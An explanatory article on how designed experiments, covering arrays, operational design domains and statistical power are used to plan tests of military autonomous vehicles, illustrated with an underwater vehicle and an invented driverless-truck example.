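# Designed experiments, combinatorial testing and scenario search for military autonomous systems

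## Why every test of an autonomous system is a sample

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues a goal without outside control while it operates. Military examples include underwater vehicles that survey the seabed, pilotless cargo helicopters, and weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Armed forces test such systems before fielding them, and much of the public literature on this testing comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD) and the laboratories that work for it. Testers run the machine under chosen conditions, record what happens, and judge from the results how it will behave under conditions they did not try.

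Every test of an autonomous system is a sample, because weather, terrain, traffic, equipment faults and enemy action can combine in more ways than any budget allows for, and most combinations always go untested. A test's worth depends on how the testers picked the conditions and on how far the results carry over to the rest.

That much also holds for a crewed ship or aircraft. But with a crew aboard, testers could get away with a smaller sample.

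### What the operator used to do

In a traditional system, a person watches the conditions and adjusts the machine so that it reaches its objective safely. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) traces much of the difficulty of testing autonomy to the loss of that person. For example, if a patrol boat handled well in calm and moderate seas during its trials, testers can fairly assume that a helmsman will slow it down in a steep sea that no trial included. If software steers the boat, they have to find out whether the software detects the steep sea and whether it then responds sensibly.

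A crew also catches bad information. DoD notes that an autonomous system may lack the operator's "sanity check", so it can steer by a corrupted position fix that a sailor would reject. Crews also fill gaps in their orders. Plans for using a weapon leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them, and problems arise when engineers have to write those assumptions down for software. The guidebook's example is a robot arm whose specification includes both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool".

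Crews even find new uses for weapons. Engineers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. When a system has no crew to adapt it, DoD expects testers to do most of the work of proving that it can handle a new use.

Human operators have always been imperfect safeguards. In missile defence, an operator may have too little time to respond usefully, and may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. Software also does not always replace the operator entirely. A truck may drive itself on clear roads, then stop and wait for a remote operator when it detects road works. Its testers must then examine the truck alone, the truck with its operator, and the switch from one to the other, including the case where the operator fails to answer.

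How much the tester's job changes depends on how the software arrives at its response. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) borrows a distinction between automatic and autonomous systems from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. An automatic system answers each stimulus with a response its designers fixed beforehand, while an autonomous system works out its response at run time, using a problem-solving method its designers supplied. Engineers can in principle test an automatic system by writing out a table of conditions and correct responses and checking the entries. The table for an autonomous system is too large to write, so Scheidt and colleagues would judge the system by what its actions did for the mission rather than by whether it took a particular action.

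They also warn test planners that once behaviour becomes autonomous, the variables that drive it are poorly defined and possibly unknown. They call the response of an autonomous system non-deterministic, which is too strong for many systems. A fixed program with no random element always returns the same output for the same input. But real sensors hardly ever deliver the same input twice, and small differences may change the output.

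### Autonomy with and without machine learning

Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine. Artificial intelligence is one way to perform the task, and machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of from explicit instructions, is one kind of artificial intelligence. A vehicle can therefore be autonomous without any learned component. It can also combine methods. The DoD guidebook describes a ground vehicle with a vision component that learned from data, a route planner that might follow complex hand-written rules, and a third component that uses the outputs of the other two to brake and steer.

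Programmers write the decision logic of conventional systems by hand, whereas AI-enabled systems derive theirs from patterns in training data, according to a manual from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests of major US weapons (DoD, 2024). An engineer can read in a hand-written rule that the vehicle turns back when its charge falls below some figure, and aim test runs at that figure. Testers cannot look up such a rule in a trained network. In an example from the guidebook, a vision component might have learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object, and tests with ordinary stop signs would never expose the mistake.

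A large hand-written program can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full, and its testers then have to learn its behaviour by observing what it does when it runs.

### An underwater vehicle and the vocabulary of test design

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated mission for an unmanned underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to travel from a launch point to a goal waypoint on the far side of a 2-kilometre area, then return to a separate recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side, which the vehicle detected with a forward-looking sonar that had a range of 1,000 metres and a 60-degree field of view. Its software estimated the distance left in the mission and, if the battery could not cover that distance, headed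 for the recovery point at once. The team deliberately kept this hand-written rule naive so that there would be abrupt changes in performance to find.

The vehicle and its software are the *system under test*. A *factor* is a condition that may affect performance. The six factors here are the east and north positions of the three obstacles. A *level* is a value that a factor takes in the test, such as 500 metres east. A *run* is one trip under one setting of all six factors, in the water or on a computer. The *response* is what the testers measure. Mullins and colleagues used two pass/fail responses, one for whether the vehicle reached the goal and one for whether it got back to the recovery point. A vehicle that turns round early can fail the first and pass the second.

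All possible settings make up the *factor space*, and the part of it in which the vehicle should work is the *operational envelope*. A real mission would add the current, the charge at launch, sonar noise and other vessels as factors. Testing every layout is already impractical with six factors, because ten positions along each axis give a million layouts and a simulated mission can last several hours.

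Testers also cannot rely on varying one factor at a time, because factors can have an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Suppose that the direct route to the goal is 2 kilometres long and that an obstacle can stand just to the left of its midpoint, just to the right, or on both sides. With either obstacle alone, the vehicle can keep to the direct route and travels no farther. Together they form a wall 800 metres wide across the route, and even the shortest way round adds about 190 metres. A tester who tried each obstacle only on its own would conclude that neither affects the distance travelled.

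The choice of response can also produce interactions. If each of two obstacles adds 100 metres to the trip, wherever the other one is, and the battery has 150 metres of range to spare, the vehicle can handle either obstacle alone but turns back when it meets both. The obstacles therefore interact when the response is pass or fail, even though their effects on distance simply add up. A pass/fail response also hides how close a run came to failing, since a vehicle that gets home with 50 metres of range left scores the same as one with 1,500. Mullins and colleagues tried a second scoring method that used continuous measures of how near the vehicle came to the goal and to the recovery point, and how much energy it had left at each.

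### Many simplified runs or a few realistic ones

Testers can set an obstacle's position exactly in a simulator, roughly on a test range and hardly at all in a naval exercise. Much of the difference between the two official kinds of testing comes from how much testers can control. *Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still building the system. When it is done live, the test team uses a closed course and controls what the vehicle meets. In *operational testing*, ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions before full production or fielding. The users plan the mission and nobody controls the sea current, so testers have to record many factors that they would have liked to set. DoD regulations call for statistical methods of test design in both kinds of testing.

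In the account that DoD gives in the guidebook, a set of runs has to satisfy two demands. Each run must be realistic enough, and there must be enough different runs to describe the system across its envelope. (Repeating one condition many times shows how much the result varies there and nothing about anywhere else.) The two demands compete for the same money. Methods that can examine very many circumstances manage it only by making simplifying assumptions, which cost accuracy. The most accurate tests, operational tests above all, are slow and expensive and cannot examine many circumstances. Between the extremes lie several compromises, which for the underwater vehicle would look roughly like this:

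| Method | What is real | What is simulated or simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | At best, the vehicle's own decision software | The vehicle, its sensors and the sea |
| Processor-in-the-loop test | The software on its onboard computer, at true speed | The vehicle, its sensors and the sea |
| Live, virtual and constructive test | The vehicle in the water | Some of the targets, threats or other vessels |
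| Live developmental test | The vehicle and its surroundings | The course of events, which the test team controls |
| Operational test | The vehicle, its users and their mission | The war, for which an exercise stands in |

Running more simulations does not make up for the lost accuracy. If the simulated sonar detects every obstacle within 1,000 metres and the real one sometimes misses, a hundred thousand simulated missions will give a very precise result for a vehicle with better sonar than the real one. A dozen missions at sea would include the real sonar, but a dozen layouts cover very little of a space of six factors. Simulation can also be slow. Mullins and colleagues note that if the software cannot run faster than real time, a simulated mission of several hours takes several hours to run.

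DoD recommends alternating between large batches of cheap, simplified runs and a few accurate tests. Testers begin with a batch on a single component, which for the underwater vehicle might be the routine that estimates the remaining distance. The batch sorts the factor space into layouts where the component does well, layouts where it fails, and layouts where the outcome is uncertain. Testers use the accurate tests on the uncertain layouts, because runs with a predictable outcome provide little information. If the results match the batch, the team adds the sonar, then the rest of the vehicle, then harder conditions, repeating the process at each stage. If the results conflict, the cause is usually a wrong assumption or a faulty model in the simplified runs, which the team corrects before repeating the batch. DoD concedes that the process may look cumbersome beside traditional testing, but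 argues that it saves money by eliminating full-system tests that would have added nothing.

The sorting is the weak step because it relies on the simulation that the accurate tests should be checking. If the simulated sonar is better than the real sonar, some layouts will be wrongly listed as safe, and a team that runs every sea trial on doubtful layouts will not find out. A few trials on layouts listed as safe would guard against that. The success rate in live runs on deliberately difficult layouts, six out of ten, is not an estimate of how often the vehicle would succeed in ordinary service, and with only ten runs, a mismatch with the simulation may be due to chance.

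### Four ways of choosing runs

Alternation still leaves open which runs go into the large batch and which few deserve a day at sea. Testers have four main ways of deciding:

- A *designed experiment* fixes the factor settings of a set of runs in advance so that analysts can separate the effects of the factors, and it yields an estimate of each effect with a stated uncertainty.
- A *covering array* is a list of runs in which every combination of levels of any two factors (or any three, or more) appears at least once, which gives evidence that no such combination went untried but no estimate of how often the system fails.
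- A *space-filling design* spreads simulation runs evenly through the factor space, and analysts fit to the results a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical approximation that predicts what the simulation would return at settings nobody has run.
- An *adaptive search* picks each new run in the light of the results so far, and produces a map of the *performance boundaries*, the regions where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance.

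## Describing the operating environment as test factors

All four methods start from a list of factors and levels, and none can vary a condition the list omits. Testers write this list mostly by judgement, before any statistical work begins.

### From a mission to a list

Suppose an army wants a driverless truck to carry ammunition from a depot to a forward unit, 40 kilometres away over dirt tracks, by day or night. Testers first break down the mission. DoD asks them to work out what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. The "how" matters because a truck could arrive on time but drive through an area where a friendly unit is firing. The truck's tasks might be to follow the track, stop for people and obstacles, and call a remote operator when it gets stuck. Testers can also divide the truck into sensors, perception, planning and control to see where each condition could cause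 problems. For example, dust affects the sensors and a heavy load affects the braking.

Planners next identify the outputs and inputs. In its guidance *Design of Experiments*, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tells them to gather subject-matter experts early and have them name the measures of performance, the factors likely to affect those measures, and the levels of each factor. For the truck, the measures might be the journey time, its shortest distance from a person, and the number of calls to the remote operator.

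Some factors, such as whether a truck is empty or full, have natural levels. Others, such as visibility in dust, are continuous, and testers must divide them into discrete levels to build a covering array, as Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) note in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*. This loses information. If the truck needs 45 metres to stop and the testers try visibilities of 20, 60 and 200 metres, they will learn that it fails at 20 and succeeds at 60, but not at what visibility in between it starts to fail.

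Knowing how the system works helps testers choose factor levels. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle, so someone testing a camera-guided truck would want low sun as a separate level. DoD warns against defining inputs too broadly or too narrowly. "Bad weather" is too broad because it combines rain and dust, and a truck that copes with one may not cope with the other. Raindrop diameter is too fine a factor to set on a test range.

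Testers then remove combinations that cannot occur, such as snow at 40°C or a high sun at midnight. They should keep combinations that are only unlikely, such as a flash flood on a desert track, because the truck may still meet one. Some possible combinations, such as real people on the track in thick dust, are too dangerous to stage and need dummies or a simulator.

The last job is to decide which factors the team can set and which it can only record. For a live test of the truck, the result might look like this:

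| Factor | Levels | Control during a live test |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Empty, half full, full | Testers set it |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | Testers choose the starting time |
| People on the track | None, one, a group | Testers set it, with dummies |
| Satellite navigation | Normal, weak, jammed | Testers set it, if the range permits jamming |
| Visibility in dust | 20, 60, 200 metres | Testers mostly record what occurs |
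| Wind | Whatever blows | Testers record it |

Lanus and colleagues make the same division for a network of satellites, where testers can simulate an attack but can only observe a storm. Recording a condition lets analysts account for it later, but only if it occurs during testing, so a month of still, damp air will provide no information about dust. The list can also change, since a condition that appears unexpectedly in the first runs can become a factor in the next.

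### Counting the combinations

DoD sorts the conditions an autonomous system may meet into five groups. Weather has ten entries, including precipitation, wind, sun angle and visibility. Terrain has eight, including vegetation, obstacles, snow and surface hardness. Background and clutter has seven, including pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic. Threats may add "a myriad" more, and teammates can vary from none to many, each with its own role and communications. DoD estimates that these conditions could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations.

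The number of combinations is the product of the number of levels of each factor, so twenty factors at three levels each give 3^20, or 3,486,784,401. At one second per run, a computer would need about 110 years to try them all. The 25 entries in the weather, terrain and clutter lists, also at three levels each, give about 850 billion combinations, not counting any factors for enemies or teammates.

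A thousand computers could run every combination of the twenty factors in about 40 days if a run really takes one second, so brute force is plausible at that size. It becomes impractical as factors or levels are added. Ten more three-level factors multiply the count by 59,049, and the same computers would need about 6,500 years. Using five levels instead of three for the original twenty factors gives 95 trillion combinations. Removing impossible combinations helps little. Ruling out one pairing of levels between two three-level factors removes a ninth of the total, and ten such deletions, each for a different two of the twenty factors, still leave more than a billion combinations.

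The number of combinations overstates the difficulty because it treats each one as a separate problem. The truck may behave identically in dry and humid air, or wind may not affect it at all. The number of factors also matters more for some methods than for others. Covering arrays grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors, while surrogate models lose accuracy quickly as factors are added.

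### Timing and the order of events

The timing of events during a mission can also vary, and DoD points out that different quantities, distances, frequencies and timings are in effect different inputs. Suppose four events occur during the truck's hour-long drive: its satellite navigation drops out, a person steps onto the track, the unit radios a new destination, and the radio link fails. These events can happen in 24 orders. If each can begin in any of the 60 minutes, there are 60^4, or nearly 13 million, possible timetables for every combination of the other factors.

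The order of events can decide the outcome. If the new destination arrives before the radio fails, the truck drives to the new place. If the radio fails first, the truck delivers its ammunition to a position that the unit has left. A list that records only whether the radio failed and whether the destination changed has the same entry for both missions.

Adding a start time for each event only partly solves the problem, because missions differ in how many events they contain. A run with two pedestrians needs a time and place for each, and those factors have no meaning in a run with none. The truck's behaviour also affects which events it meets. A pedestrian who steps out at kilometre 20 in the thirtieth minute will test the brakes only if the truck is there, and a truck that slowed down for dust earlier will be somewhere else. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command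 and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of such systems as a trajectory, in which each output becomes the next input. The paper is about software that assists commanders, but the point applies equally to vehicles.

One remedy is to write a scenario template and make its details the factors. In the template "navigation fails, then a pedestrian appears", the factors could be the delay between the two events and the distance ahead of the truck at which the pedestrian steps out. Triggering the pedestrian by the truck's position instead of at a set time ensures that they meet. Each template has an ordinary factor space, which any of the four methods can handle. But somebody has to think of the templates, and a sequence that fits none of them will not be tested.

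### Operational design domains

Makers of driverless cars face the same open-ended world, and they deal with it by specifying an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adopts the definition of the engineering society SAE and mentions restrictions on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. A robotaxi's ODD might consist of mapped city streets without snow.

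*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the operational domain, which is all the physical surroundings in which vehicles travel (terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic). The ODD is the subset in which engineers have designed a particular vehicle to operate safely. They specify it with statements about attributes, which they can take from a standard classification such as ISO 34503. In test design terms, the attributes are factors and the ODD is a region of the factor space. Aircraft designers have long used the same idea with fewer factors. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that a flight envelope specifies, at a minimum, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to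 that of sound) in which an aircraft type must operate properly.

The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions that testers must cover. A company that cannot show that its car handles snow can exclude snow from the ODD and not drive the car when it snows. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats the ODD as a useful framework for cars, which drive in the relatively structured environment of roads.

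An armed force is less free to limit a system to the conditions its evidence covers, because the mission determines where the system has to work, and missions change. DoD gives the example of a GPS-guided aircraft designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict and later needed in a major war where GPS is unavailable. A ground vehicle built for American roads might likewise have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings.

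An enemy can also push a system out of its envelope on purpose. Jamming will probably become more frequent once the enemy learns that it works, whereas the frequency of fog doesn't depend on how well a car handles it. Lanus and colleagues accept that testers may be unable to define an advanced adversary's capabilities beforehand. In *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the UK Ministry of Defence ties dependability to a given context of mission, people and environment, and concedes that a fast-changing environment can leave considerable uncertainty.

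A military system can still have a stated envelope if commanders treat it as the conditions under which the evidence applies, not as a promise about where the system will be used. Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence cannot support broad claims about the behaviour of whole agentic systems, but that it could support narrower claims, such as one confined to a bounded mission envelope, if the methods mature. One such claim is that the truck works on dirt tracks while satellite navigation is available. A commander can use this claim if the truck, or somebody watching it, can detect the loss of satellite navigation.

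### Ways of shrinking the space

Even within a boundary, the space of operating conditions is usually too large to test in full. Testers can reduce it in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

*Screening* means running a preliminary experiment and dropping the factors that make no visible difference. Dropping eight of the twenty factors leaves 531,441 combinations, which would take about six days to run at one second each. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a version for machine learning and reports its results for labelled satellite images of aircraft. For each combination of conditions, the procedure trains a new model on images that lack that combination, then compares the model's performance on test images with and without it. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of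 day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that are real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model finds). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither.

A team that measured only precision would therefore have dropped season from its list. Screening one factor at a time can also discard factors that have an effect only in combination, such as the underwater vehicle's two obstacles.

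Testers can also *split the system* into components. If ten of the truck's factors affect only its perception and the other ten only its planner, two tests of 3^10 runs each could replace the 3.5 billion runs. The two tests would total 118,098 runs and take about 33 hours. But DoD warns that even integration tests may not reveal every behaviour that emerges when the whole system operates in the field.

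Testing components separately tends to miss problems in how they work together. Lanus and colleagues give the example of off-the-shelf control software that may crash when connected to a particular sensor because it was not designed for the range of values the sensor produces. Richard and colleagues add that components can produce outputs that are each valid but conflict with one another. Separate tests may also be too easy for components that depend on the output of earlier ones. For example, a planner that did well with perfect obstacle maps has not yet been tested with the maps that the truck's perception system produces in dust.

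*Merging levels* is simpler. With two levels per factor instead of three, twenty factors give 1,048,576 combinations, which would take 12 days. But with only two levels, testers cannot detect a drop in performance in the middle of the range. A thermal camera may find a parked vehicle by day and at night but lose it around dusk, when the metal and the ground reach the same temperature. Testers who merge dusk into night and then happen to hold all their night runs at midnight will miss the problem.

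*Weighting by expected use* leaves the space unchanged and puts most of the runs where the system will spend most of its time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the weights matter, using the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94% accuracy. A second tester reverses the numbers and gets 86%. Neither has made a mistake in the test itself, but Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection because it takes no account of how often each condition occurs. This objection is sound if the aim is to estimate a success rate, but has less force if the aim is to find faults.

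For an environment with many factors, Wiesbrock has the modeller specify how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another (summer is warmer than winter, for instance). Algorithms then calculate how often the combinations occur. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on driverless trains, and a railway can record how often conditions such as morning fog occur. No comparable records exist for a future war, and the enemy will also try to change the frequencies.

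Proportional sampling also tends to miss rare conditions. If a condition arises in one mission in a thousand, 300 runs drawn in proportion to expected use have a 74% chance of never including it. Testers can avoid this by running the rare condition deliberately, keeping its results separate, and applying the weights afterwards. The two testers of the cat-and-dog program could have reached 90.7% in the same way. In a military test, the team still needs to estimate how often the rare condition occurs, and it should show how much the overall result changes if that estimate is wrong.

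### Coverage and the factors nobody listed

Coverage measures how much of the listed space the tests have reached. Lanus and Freeman illustrate it with a table of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features, which are whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young or lays eggs, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features make three pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, so there are 12 combinations to cover. The four animals cover ten of them, or 83%. The two missing combinations are an animal with hair that lays eggs and an egg-laying animal that lives in the ocean. Adding an echidna and a cod would raise the coverage to 100%.

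Suppose all six records came from daylight photographs, and we add light (day or night) as a fourth feature. There are now 24 combinations, and the table contains 18 of them, so coverage falls from 100% to 75% even though the animals are the same. The earlier figure was correct only for the original three features.

Testers therefore have to report separately whether the runs covered the list and whether the list contains the conditions that matter. DoD defines test adequacy as comprehensive sampling across the input conditions, which addresses the first question more directly than the second, though it also warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve if planners don't identify relevant conditions early. Lanus and Freeman say more directly that leaving out important features, or including unimportant ones, can make coverage figures misleading. They add that with AI the conditions that affect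 performance may not be known beforehand, because the requirements are often implicit in the training data.

Some omissions are oversights. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019) gives the example of Canton Avenue, unofficially the steepest street in the world, which is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A tester who lists "city streets" and "snow" could test that combination on level asphalt and never find out what the car does on Canton Avenue.

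Test results can reveal that a factor was left out if that factor varies during the test. If the truck stops for a dummy in six runs out of ten with every listed factor at the same setting, either the system has some randomness or an unlisted condition is changing. Broad records of each run, including details such as the position of the sun and dirt on the lens, may help analysts find out which.

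If the missing factor stays constant, there is no such warning. A truck tested only on pale desert tracks may perform well in every repetition and then fail on dark forest soil. Holding some of the runs at a second site changes many unlisted conditions at once. This can show that the list is incomplete, though it will not identify which condition caused a failure, and it takes far less effort than trying to guess every condition in advance.

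Other omissions will be discovered only in service. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* calls for methods for determining whether a system has left its operating envelope or is relying on an incorrect model of it. If the truck gets stuck in mud deeper than its stated limit, the limit was right and the truck should not have been there. If it gets stuck in mud well within the limit, some other condition, perhaps the clay content of the soil, belongs on the list, and the testers have to revisit the runs they had counted as covering mud.

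## What a designed experiment can show and how many runs it needs

Once testers have a list of factors, a designed experiment can show how much each factor changes the response and whether the factors interact. It needs far fewer runs than there are combinations of factor settings, and planners can calculate in advance how large an effect the runs are likely to detect. Both advantages come from statistical theory and depend on a few assumptions about the system.

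### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the team testing the driverless truck wants to know how far away the truck can detect a dummy standing on the track. The team picks three factors with two levels each: light (day or night), air (clear or dusty) and speed (slow or fast). At the fast speed, the truck needs 45 metres to stop.

The obvious plan is to start from easy conditions and change one thing at a time. In slow daytime runs through clear air, the truck detects the dummy at 82 metres. Night cuts that by 9 metres, dust by 15 and the fast speed by 4. (All the truck's results here are invented.) Adding up the losses, the team predicts that a fast truck on a dusty night will detect the dummy at 54 metres, with 9 metres to spare. But suppose the team then tries all eight combinations, four times each:

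| Combination | Light | Air | Speed | Average detection distance (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Slow | 82 m |
| 2 | Night | Clear | Slow | 73 m |
| 3 | Day | Dusty | Slow | 67 m |
| 4 | Night | Dusty | Slow | 33 m |
| 5 | Day | Clear | Fast | 78 m |
| 6 | Night | Clear | Fast | 71 m |
| 7 | Day | Dusty | Fast | 61 m |
| 8 | Night | Dusty | Fast | 31 m |

On a dusty night, the fast truck detects the dummy at 31 metres, too late to stop. The one-at-a-time plan did not test this case, because none of the combinations it used (1, 2, 3 and 5) has both night and dust. Lillard and Freeman's *Taking the Next Step* lists one-at-a-time testing among the older approaches that cannot adequately describe modern systems.

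### Main effects and interactions

The eight rows form a two-level *full factorial design*, which includes every combination of the levels. The *main effect* of a factor is the average response at one level minus the average at the other. The four night rows average 52 metres and the four day rows average 72, so the main effect of night is −20 metres. The main effect of dust is −28 metres, and that of fast speed is −3.5 metres.

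The team finds the interaction between light and dust by calculating the effect of dust separately for day and night. By day, dust cuts the average from 80 to 64 metres, a loss of 16. At night, it cuts the average from 72 to 32, a loss of 40. By convention, the interaction is half the difference between the two effects, which is (−40 + 16)/2 = −12 metres.

If L, D and S stand for light, dust and speed, with −1 for the easier level and +1 for the harder, an equation summarises the table:

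distance = 62 − 10L − 14D − 1.75S − 6LD

The 62 is the overall average, and each coefficient is half the corresponding effect because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. For a fast truck on a dusty night, the equation gives 30.25 metres, close to the 31 in the table. The equation leaves out the three remaining interactions because they are 1.5 metres or less.

The factorial design also gives more precise answers for the same number of runs. It estimates each main effect by comparing 16 runs with the other 16. A one-at-a-time plan with the same precision would need 16 runs at the starting point and 16 more for each of the three changes, or 64 in all, and would still not measure the interaction.

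An interaction can also hide a main effect. In a 12-run training example from DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a sensor detects slow and fast targets at nearly the same average range, 3.8 and 3.6. But it detects fast targets at longer range when they use countermeasures (3.2 against 1.4) and slow targets at longer range when they don't (6.3 against 4.0). A tester who looked only at main effects would drop target speed from the list of factors.

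DOT&E uses the same example to show what a model adds to a table of averages. Each of the four conditions has only three runs, which give a very rough estimate of its scatter. If the scatter is the same in every condition, analysts can pool all 12 runs to estimate it. For a 95% confidence interval, this reduces the multiplier on the standard error from 4.3 to 2.3. In the example, pooling shortened the intervals by 25% to 50%. If one condition is much noisier than the others, its pooled interval will be too short.

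### Fractional designs and aliasing

Twenty factors, even with only two levels each, give too many combinations to run in full. A *fractional factorial design* uses a chosen subset of them. For the truck, the team could run only combinations 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each factor still appears twice at each level, and the averages are easy to compute.

The fast runs in this half average 54.5 metres and the slow runs average 70, so speed seems to reduce the average by 15.5 metres. In the full table the reduction is 3.5 metres. The other 12 metres come from the interaction between light and dust. In these four combinations the truck goes fast exactly when light and dust are both easy or both hard, so no analysis of the results can separate the effect of speed from the light-dust interaction. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*.

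Running the other half separates the effect of speed from the interaction. In that half, the fast speed seems to add 8.5 metres. The average of −15.5 and 8.5 is −3.5, which is the true effect of speed. Half the difference between them is −12, which is the interaction.

*Resolution* describes how much a two-level design mixes up effects. Under the definitions in DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a resolution III design may confuse main effects with two-factor interactions. A resolution IV design keeps main effects clear of two-factor interactions but may confuse those interactions with one another. A resolution V design separates all main effects and two-factor interactions. Higher resolution generally requires more runs. A standard resolution IV design can fit 20 factors into 64 runs. Estimating all the two-factor interactions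 as well takes at least 211 runs, because there are 20 main effects, 190 two-factor interactions and an overall average to estimate.

Teams often start with a fraction of the possible combinations and add runs where the results are ambiguous. Testers of an F-15 radar upgrade considered seven factors that might affect how well the radar detects moving ground vehicles. They planned to run 32 of the 128 combinations first, followed by up to 20 more runs.

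The same confusion can arise by accident when nobody designs the test. Early data on the Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned vehicle that tows a sonar, showed lower detection in some trials. DOT&E could not tell whether the cause was how the sonar was mounted, the test location or something else, because they had changed together. Factors that only partly overlap also make the estimates less precise. Planners measure this with the *variance inflation factor*, which is 1 when a factor varies independently of the rest. At a value of 4, the confidence interval for that factor's effect is twice as wide as it would be if the factor varied independently. DOT&E suggests staying below 5.

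### Curves, awkward spaces and slow changes

With two levels per factor, testers can fit only straight lines. *Response-surface designs* add levels so that testers can also fit curves. A common one, the central composite design, has the corners of a two-level factorial, a point in the centre, and a pair of points along each axis. With three factors that makes 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 combinations, enough to estimate the ten coefficients of a full quadratic: an average, three slopes, three interactions and three curvatures. For a test of how easily a cargo ship sets off mines, planners chose a design of this type, with some runs repeated. It let them test five distances between ship and mine within a budget of 15 to 30 runs.

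Standard designs require every combination of factor settings to be possible, which is often not the case in weapon tests. A missile launched from 20,000 feet, for instance, may be unable to hit a target one nautical mile away. Testers then use *optimal designs*. They give a computer the list of possible runs, the number they can make and the equation they intend to fit, and the computer searches for the best set of runs by a chosen criterion. A D-optimal design makes the estimates of the coefficients as precise as possible overall. An I-optimal design minimises the average uncertainty of the model's predictions across the envelope, and a G-optimal design minimises the maximum uncertainty. An early plan for the AC-130J gunship used a D-optimal design of 69 runs, plus 8 extra, to cover eight factors with hundreds of combinations.

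"Optimal" here means optimal for the chosen equation. If testers leave an interaction out of that equation, the runs the computer picks may not reveal it.

All these designs also assume that the team can run the combinations in random order. Random order keeps gradual changes, such as a crew getting better with practice, from looking like the effect of a factor. But some factors are slow to change. The *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020) of OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's operational test command, gives the example of day and night. If a 12-run test alternated between them, the team would complete only two runs a day. A *split-plot design* groups the runs instead. The team does three runs in the late afternoon, waits for dark and does three more, varying the other factors at random within each group.

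Grouping runs into sessions makes the estimate of the slow factor's effect less precise. Suppose the truck's detection distance has a standard deviation of 4 metres from run to run, and another 4 metres from session to session because of conditions such as moonlight and haze. With two day sessions and two night sessions of three runs each, the standard error of the day-night difference is √(4² + 4²/3) = 4.6 metres. Ten times as many runs in each session would lower it only to 4.1. Doubling the number of sessions would lower it to 3.3, with 24 runs in total. OPTEVFOR tells its testers to expect less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect of a slow factor. They can still measure the effects of the other factors well, and how those effects differ between day and night, because those comparisons are made within sessions.

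Some factors change too slowly to alternate within one experiment. Alternating between winter and summer would take years, so OPTEVFOR has testers run a separate design in each season. The team can then describe how the system performs in each season but cannot attribute a difference between them to the weather, since the crew or the software may also have changed.

### Confidence, power and 32 runs

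*Confidence* is the probability that a test finds no effect when none exists. *Power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Power rises with the number of runs and the size of the effect, and falls as scatter in the results or the required confidence increases.

The truck's 32 runs put 16 at each level of every factor. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants to detect an effect as large as one standard deviation of the run-to-run scatter, which is 4 metres. With σ for that standard deviation, the calculation has three steps:

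1. The difference between two averages of 16 runs has a standard error of σ × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.354σ.
2. For a 5% risk, the team reports an effect if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.693σ.
3. If the true difference is σ, the threshold lies 0.307σ below it, which is 0.87 standard errors. A normally distributed result exceeds such a threshold 81% of the time.

The team also has to estimate σ from the same runs, which lowers the power to about 78%. If the analysis includes enough other effects to use up half the data, power drops to 76%. Power is still roughly 80% in both cases.

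The figure applies to each two-level factor separately, so adding a factor does not by itself require more runs, though adding levels usually does. In a 32-run plan for a naval computer network, DOT&E calculated a power of 93% for detecting a one-standard-deviation effect of a two-level factor, but 60% for a four-level factor with eight runs at each level. The 93% is higher than the truck's 81% because the calculation allows a 20% risk of false alarms. OPTEVFOR normally aims for 80% power at 80% confidence.

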